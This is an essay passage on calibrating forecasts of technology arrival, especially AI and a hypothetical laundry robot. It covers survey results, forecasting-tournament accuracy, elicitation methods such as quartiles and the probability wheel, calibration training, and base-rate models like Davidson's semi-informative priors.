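The method works because a forecaster's median should be too low half the time. Suppose the laundry forecaster writes down her median expectation for each of the next ten robot demonstrations. If seven turn out better, she should probably expect more from the eleventh. But there is a 17% chance that seven or more of ten independent results will exceed her medians even if those medians are exactly right. She also has to record the disappointments, which are easy to miss because companies publicise their successes. And since the method counts surprises without measuring their size, she can use it to correct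 her median but not to check whether events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

Two forecasters disagreed in 2022 about how much to infer from surprise, after language models had done much better than predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. One argued that if forecasts kept underestimating the pace of progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The other thought a few results were too little evidence, and cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions that had found weak evidence of the opposite error. Even so, the second forecaster had moved their median date for human-level AI earlier, to about 2050, partly because of the mathematics results.

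Balanced surprises also correct only the expected pace of progress, and an arrival date depends on the remaining distance as well. Soares judged that distance partly by comparing AI in 1970 with AI in 2021, and thought it was plausibly smaller than the distance covered between those years. Carlsmith compared this with brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in a computer. Neuroscience had made impressive progress for more than fifty years, yet he found it plausible that researchers had done less than half the work, because emulation might require a huge amount of tedious data-gathering. He cited his colleague Ajeya Cotra on the limits of "subjective impressiveness extrapolation", or judging distance by how impressive progress feels.

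Even if the laundry forecaster learns to predict demonstrations perfectly, so that none surprise her, she could still be twenty years wrong about when a shop will sell the robot.

### Numbers that forecasters withhold or forget

Some forecasters dislike turning their views into numbers. One AI researcher, writing about when AGI would arrive, gave three reasons. Readers copy published probabilities from one another and form camps around them. A probability also hides the reasoning behind it. Finally, it mixes things the forecaster has thought about, such as which ideas are still missing, with things the forecaster knows nothing about, such as how many people will be doing original research in fifteen years.

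The researcher still gave some numbers, but warned that they had almost no basis: 3% to 10% for the next ten to fifteen years, another 40% to 45% for the following 45 years or so, and a median of about 2075. The first two figures add up to between 43% and 55% over roughly sixty years, which fits the median. So a person can feel that the numbers are close to arbitrary and still keep them consistent. The third objection also applies to surprise, because "I would be mildly surprised" combines what the forecaster knows with what she doesn't. It also gives readers less chance than numbers do to check whether her answers are consistent.

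Other forecasters state numbers willingly but can't recover their old ones. Another researcher, looking back over 2025, reported that their median date for AI to fully automate AI research had moved from about January 2032 to January 2034, and the date by which they gave it a 25% chance had moved from July 2028 to July 2030. The researcher had partly reconstructed the earlier figures from an old comment, and wasn't sure they would have been willing to state exactly those numbers at the time. They wrote the post to correct people who thought the forecast had changed a lot, but the size of the change depended on that reconstruction.

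The researcher wanted a record of the new numbers but worried about becoming anchored to them, since someone who learns as much as they should will often find their past views confused. Publishing does carry that risk. But if the laundry forecaster has no record from 2026, she will have to work out in 2033 what she meant by "mildly surprised", and hindsight bias may have changed her memory by then.

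### When "surprised by progress" has a score

People who say that AI progress surprised them may misremember what they expected. Surveys that collect forecasts beforehand avoid this problem. Epoch AI reviewed one in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting powerful AI soon, made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
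| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

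By Soares's method, five outcomes were above the median forecast and two were below. But the RE-Bench and FrontierMath results were so close to the forecasts that hardly anyone would call them surprises, and without them three outcomes were above and two below. How much this group should raise its expectations therefore depends on how large a miss must be to count as a surprise.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue also grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters who explained their reasoning had expected it to double or triple.

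Forecasters in the survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to conclude that the forecasters' 30% should have been higher.

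The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a longer period. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On one question, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The experts' figure was close to Christiano's 8%. Under the scoring rule he and Yudkowsky had agreed on, Yudkowsky's 16% beat the superforecasters' 2.3% by 2.8 bits.

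Across the Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and experts 24.6%. These four results are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI than the one medal is, but they aren't independent, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So a forecaster who corrected for past surprises using only AI results would expect faster progress from every technology, while one who used climate technology would expect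 slower progress. It isn't clear which a laundry robot resembles more, since it needs both capable software and cheap hardware.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

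Epoch AI's review suggests why people who expected powerful AI early and people who expected it late predicted 2025 about equally well. Eli Lifland, who expects powerful AI soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades, disagree mainly about how well benchmark results indicate progress towards it, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

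Suppose two forecasters both give the laundry robot a 4% chance of arriving in each of the next three years, if it hasn't already arrived. One expects the annual chance to stay at 4%, and the other expects it to fall to 1% afterwards because investors will lose patience. Their scores for those three years will be identical whatever happens, but the first gives a 56% chance of arrival within twenty years and the second gives 25%. Short-range scores can show whether a forecaster uses "surprised" too strongly or too weakly for events a year or two away. To correct her forecasts for 2045 in the same way, she has to assume that her errors stay the same over longer periods.

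More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. This will test forecasts over a longer period, but the answer will depend on one person's opinion.

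## Procedures for getting from surprise to a number

A forecaster can compare the milestone with something else until the two seem equally surprising or equally likely, rather than guessing a percentage for "mildly surprised". The forecaster then works out the probability from the match. Decision analysts, who advise companies and governments on uncertain choices, interview experts this way. They usually ask about likelihood or bets, so experiments on their methods are only indirect evidence about surprise.

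### Splitting the calendar

The quartile method divides the future into four periods that the forecaster considers equally likely to contain the arrival. Adapted to surprise, it has four steps:

1. She picks a date and asks which would surprise her more, learning that the laundry robot had arrived by then or learning that it hadn't. She moves the date until the two seem equally surprising, say at the end of 2046. This is her median.
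2. She supposes that the robot did arrive by the end of 2046 and splits that period in the same way. If the dividing date is the end of 2034, she gives arrival by then a 25% chance.
3. She supposes that it didn't arrive by the end of 2046 and splits the rest of the future, including "never". If the dividing date is 2070, she gives arrival by then a 75% chance.
4. As a check, she asks whether arrival between 2035 and 2070 would surprise her as much as arrival outside those years.

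She doesn't have to say how strong her surprise is or what "mild" means to her. If equally probable outcomes surprise her equally, she splits the probability in half each time she matches her surprise at two outcomes. But in Ginther and Cheng's murder cases, Bob's guilt surprised people less than their own probability estimates would suggest. If the technology's arrival also surprises her less than its probability would suggest, her dates will be too early.

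She may also find that neither arrival nor non-arrival would surprise her at any date from 2040 to 2055. A bet can help her settle on one date in that range. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes a kind of roulette in which an expert has one chip and wins an imaginary $1,000 if she puts it on the period that turns out to be right. The interviewer moves the date that divides the two periods until she doesn't care which one she bets on. The manual advises against splitting the periods again after the quartiles, because each split depends on the earlier ones and the errors build up.

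### How often the truth falls outside the range

Alpert and Raiffa tested how well people set such ranges in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). Students at Harvard Business School gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values for quantities such as the share of students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. Different groups received different instructions for the extremes. The table shows the results as reported in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a research review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976).

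| Instruction for the two extreme values | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a lower value, 1% chance of a higher one | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% chance of a lower value, 0.1% chance of a higher one | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | Not specified | 38% |

The quartiles were too close together as well. Half the true values should have fallen between them, but only a third did.

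The last row of the table is the most worrying for a forecaster who thinks in terms of surprise, because 38% of the true values were beyond the point that students had called astonishing. Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe an expert who used the same two labels when predicting attendance at 175 film showings, and only 5% of the true figures fell outside them. So "astonishing" could correspond to very different probabilities depending on who uses it.

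Stael von Holstein and Matheson blame overly narrow ranges on anchoring, which means starting from a likely value and not moving far enough from it. They recommend supposing that an extreme outcome has happened and explaining how. The forecaster would explain how a robot came to be on sale in 2029, and then why there was still none in 2090. Maguire and colleagues found that explanations reduce surprise, which here helps to widen a range that is probably too narrow.

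The check in step 4 may lead people to narrow their ranges when they should widen them. When two experimenters urged 37 graduate students to make sure that half the probability lay between their quartiles, most of those who changed their ranges made them narrower. Only 25% of the true values fell between the quartiles. In another experiment, six people set ranges and later chose among bets based on them. They preferred to bet that the true value was inside the range, although too narrow a range should have made betting on the outside more attractive.

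*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests choosing a range intuitively and then widening it by a fixed amount. If a typical "50%" range contains the truth only 33% of the time, it should be about one and a half times as wide, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For quantities that can't be negative, the post applies this correction to logarithms.

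The forecaster's quartiles are 8 and 44 years from the end of 2026. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(8 × 44), or 18.8 years, and each quartile differs from it by a factor of 2.35. Raising 2.35 to the power of 1.5 gives 3.6, so the new quartiles are 5.2 and 67 years away. She now puts a 25% chance on arrival by early 2032, instead of by the end of 2034.

That is a large change to base on the average person's error. Alpert and Raiffa warned that the error varies a lot between people and between questions. In the blog post's example, which estimates the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage, the original range already contained the answer.

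She could also choose dates and estimate a probability for each, instead of choosing probabilities and estimating dates. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 34% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when they named values for set probabilities, but only 5% did when they named probabilities for set values. Each group had only seven to nine people, and weather forecasters in another experiment did better with set probabilities. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, a British review, lists this choice among the techniques with conflicting evidence. In the AI surveys, asking for probabilities by set years produced later timelines than asking for dates, so she should try both methods and investigate any large difference.

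### Coins, dice and a wheel

She can also compare the robot's arrival with an event whose probability she knows. If arrival by the end of 2032 would surprise her more than two heads in a row but less than three, her probability is between 12.5% and 25%. hamishtodd1 proposes using a 30-sided die with eleven green faces and asking whether an outcome would be more or less surprising than a given number of green rolls in a row. One green roll has a 37% chance, two in a row have 13%, and three have 5%.

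This puts a number on "mild". But if Baras and Na'aman are right that significance adds to surprise, the robot will surprise her more than an equally improbable run of heads would, and her probability estimate will be too low. She can reduce this problem by asking herself which event is more likely, or which she would rather bet on.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson measure a forecaster's probability with a "probability wheel", a spinning disc with an orange sector and a blue one. The forecaster chooses between winning $100 if the robot arrives by the end of 2032 and winning $100 if the pointer stops on orange. The interviewer enlarges the orange sector if she prefers to bet on the robot, and shrinks it if she prefers the wheel, until she has no preference. The orange share of the disc is then her probability. They recommend the wheel for probabilities between 10% and 90%, because people find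 it hard to judge the size of a very thin sector. Based on their experience as interviewers, they call it one of their most useful tools.

Unlike an ordinary bet, the wheel doesn't require her to risk any money. Both choices offer the same prize, so a general dislike of gambling shouldn't favour either. But the prizes must arrive on the same day. If the wheel pays today and the robot pays in 2033, she may choose the wheel only because she doesn't want to wait.

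She may also favour the wheel because she knows its odds, like the people in Go's study who avoided the urn with unknown contents. To find out, she can repeat the procedure with a prize for non-arrival. Suppose arrival matches a 15% orange sector and non-arrival matches a 75% one. These add up to 90% instead of 100%, so her probability of arrival could be anywhere from 15% to 25%.

These comparisons help only if the event is clearly defined. A question passes the manual's "clairvoyance test" if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. The laundry robot question passes if its resolution criteria specify the tasks, the price and the deadline. "Human-level AI" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as human-level.

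### What training changes

Alpert and Raiffa gave some groups feedback on ten questions, told them to spread out their extreme values, and then asked ten more. In two groups combined, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23%, and the share between the quartiles rose from 33% to 44%. In another group, the share outside the 98% range fell from 21% to 9%, and the share between the quartiles rose from 36% to 43%. Training brought the share between the quartiles fairly close to the correct 50%, but true values still fell outside the 98% range far more often than 2% of the time.

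The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

The Good Judgment Project provides a much larger test, using real forecasts. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive an hour of online training or none. The training explained probabilities, warned about overconfidence and told people to consider how often similar events had happened. The table shows how far average confidence exceeded the share of correct forecasts, in percentage points.

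| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group in a four-year series of these tournaments. This is a good result for so little training, and the random assignment makes it convincing. However, the forecasters were already well calibrated without training, received regular scores, and answered questions that stayed open for an average of only 114 days. Even under these conditions, events that people called certain happened only 84% of the time.

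### A practice record for "mild"

The laundry forecaster can get similar feedback on her own vocabulary. She collects technology events that will resolve within a year under clear rules, such as a company shipping a product by its announced date. She pictures each one happening and writes down her reaction before looking at anyone else's forecast. She continues until she has labelled 40 events "mildly surprising if it happened".

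Suppose 9 of the 40 happen. The share is 22.5%, but another 40 events might have given a different result. With *p* = 0.225, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives roughly 12% to 37%.

If she applies this to "arrives by the end of 2032", she gets a range of 12% to 37%, with 22.5% as a reasonable single figure. If the annual hazard is constant, arrival could become more likely than not anywhere from the mid-2030s to 2059. The record is evidence against the original reading of "mild" as 10%, because at that rate nine or more of the 40 events would happen only about 1.5% of the time. But she can't use the record to distinguish the other two readings, 20% and 35%.

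The formula also assumes independent events. If the 40 events are related and contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to about 10% to 44%, and all three readings are possible again.

Applying the record to the robot also assumes that "mildly surprised" means the same thing for an event six months away as for one six years away, which may not be true.

People tend to neglect the length of the forecast period. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that someone may give similar probabilities to a major war in the Middle East within a month and within a year. Suppose the forecaster would be mildly surprised if the robot arrived within one year and equally surprised if it arrived within six. If mild surprise means 22.5% for one year and the annual hazard stays the same, the probability for six years is 78%.

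Judgement may also get worse as forecasts reach further ahead. In a business game that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 32 graduate students predicted events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The true values fell outside their extreme limits 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three. *Long range subjective probability* cites many scholars who argue that predictability must fall over longer periods because small random influences compound. A forecaster whose mild surprise translates reliably into a probability over six months could therefore be wrong much more often over six years.

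The events also differ, because a product with an announced shipping date usually exists in some form, while the robot may depend on an advance that nobody has made. This could make 22.5% too high, but neglect of time could make it too low, so she doesn't know which way to correct it. She could add practice events that are two or three years away and see whether "mild" ones happen about as often. If they do, the assumption would be more believable, though applying it to six years would still be an extrapolation.

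Lichtenstein and colleagues raise two further problems with correcting judgements from a past record. First, the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. If a forecaster's "mildly surprising" events happen 22.5% of the time and her "unsurprising" ones 60%, a robot whose arrival would be mildly surprising and whose absence would be unsurprising gets probabilities that total only 82.5%. Second, a forecaster who knows about the correction may change her answers. Once she learns that her "mildly surprising" events happen more often than she thought, she may start using the term differently, and the old record will no longer apply.

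### Checking one date against another

Suppose that, at the end of 2026, the forecaster would be mildly surprised if the robot arrived by the end of 2032, and also mildly surprised if it had not arrived by the end of 2038. Each reaction sounds reasonable on its own. If she reads both as 20%, the chance that the robot has not arrived falls from 80% at the end of 2032 to 20% at the end of 2038.

The annual hazard for the first six years is again 3.7%. Over the next six years, the chance of no robot has to fall from 80% to 20%, a quarter of its earlier value, so the annual hazard is 1 − 0.25^(1/6), or 20.6%. From 2033 onwards, the chance that the robot arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already, must be between five and six times what it was before.

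The size of the jump depends on what "mildly surprised" means.

| Reading of both reactions | Annual hazard, 2027–2032 | Annual hazard, 2033–2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 30.7% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 20.6% |
| 35% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| 38% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

There is no jump in the hazard only if "mild" means about 38%. A forecaster who believes the hazard is constant but insists that "mild" means 20% is contradicting herself.

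She might be able to defend the jump if, for example, manufacturers have announced factories that will open in 2033, or she expects steady progress to make robot hands good enough around then. The hazard can rise smoothly between the two periods, since 3.7% and 20.6% are only averages. But she is giving a 60% chance to a six-year period, 2033 to 2038. Alpert and Raiffa's students were usually wrong to be so precise, so she should have a specific reason for it.

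Otherwise she must revise one of her reactions. If the hazard stays at 3.7% a year, there is a 64% chance of no robot by the end of 2038, so its absence shouldn't surprise her. If she is more confident about 2038 and assumes a constant hazard, that hazard must be 12.6% a year. The robot then has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, so its arrival by then shouldn't surprise her either.

The same check can expose neglect of time in published forecasts. In one experiment, ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and others gave a 41% chance that it would fall within six. Together, these answers imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which imply about 11% for the second period, a believable decline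 from 15%.

### Starting from base rates

All these procedures are meant to improve a gut reaction. A sceptic would start instead with how often similar technologies have arrived, or with an explicit model, and consult the reaction only afterwards. Two experiments support this approach. In Prime and Shultz's, people who rated their surprise gave too little weight to base rates. In the other, 31 people gave ranges for 14 quantities, such as a future consumer price index, with the historical figures in front of them. The true values fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. The range from the lowest to the highest historical figure would have contained the true value for 11 of the 14 quantities.

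The number of years in which a technology has failed to arrive can be used to estimate its chance of arriving in the future. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting 64 failed years from 1956, when AI research began, gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2036.

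But Laplace's rule starts with a strangely high probability. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, researchers using it in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower figure based on other ambitious technologies. In one version of his model, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers the probability of success by 2036 to 4%. He also counts trials by number of researchers and computing power instead of by years, and combines the versions into a central estimate of 8%.

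The forecaster can do something similar for the robot. Suppose companies have tried seriously for 20 years without success, and she would have given them a 1 in 30 chance of success in the first year. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the chance for the next year is now 1/(30 + 20), or 2%, and the chance of arrival within six years is 6/55, or 11%. Her feelings about robots affect these estimates only through the initial 1 in 30.

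Defenders of intuition can reply that this exception matters a great deal. A first-year chance of 1 in 10 would give 17% by the end of 2032, and 1 in 100 would give 5%. Her choice of first-year chance depends on which past technologies she thinks are similar. Davidson acknowledges the same difficulty. Other inputs he finds plausible give anywhere from 1% to 18% by 2036, and he weights the different versions by intuition. He sometimes adjusts the inputs after considering whether the resulting probability seems reasonable.

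A model can also leave out the most important evidence. Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be to the goal, and his central estimate was only a 20% chance of reaching it by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the institute's panel would recognise artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from progress that a count of failed years leaves out.

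Still, inputs based on judgement are easier to criticise than a conclusion based on judgement. Someone who knows the history of dishwashers can dispute "1 in 30", but nobody else can inspect the forecaster's mild surprise. She therefore has good reason to start with the model when she can find a reasonable comparison. She should write down her reaction before she calculates anything, because a reaction that has already influenced the inputs can't serve as an independent check on the result.

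In her case, the model gives 5% to 17%, and her practice record gives 12% to 37%. The ranges overlap from 12% to 17%, so she might publish 15%. To go higher, she should be able to name something the model leaves out, such as a robot that has already folded laundry in homes it had never seen.
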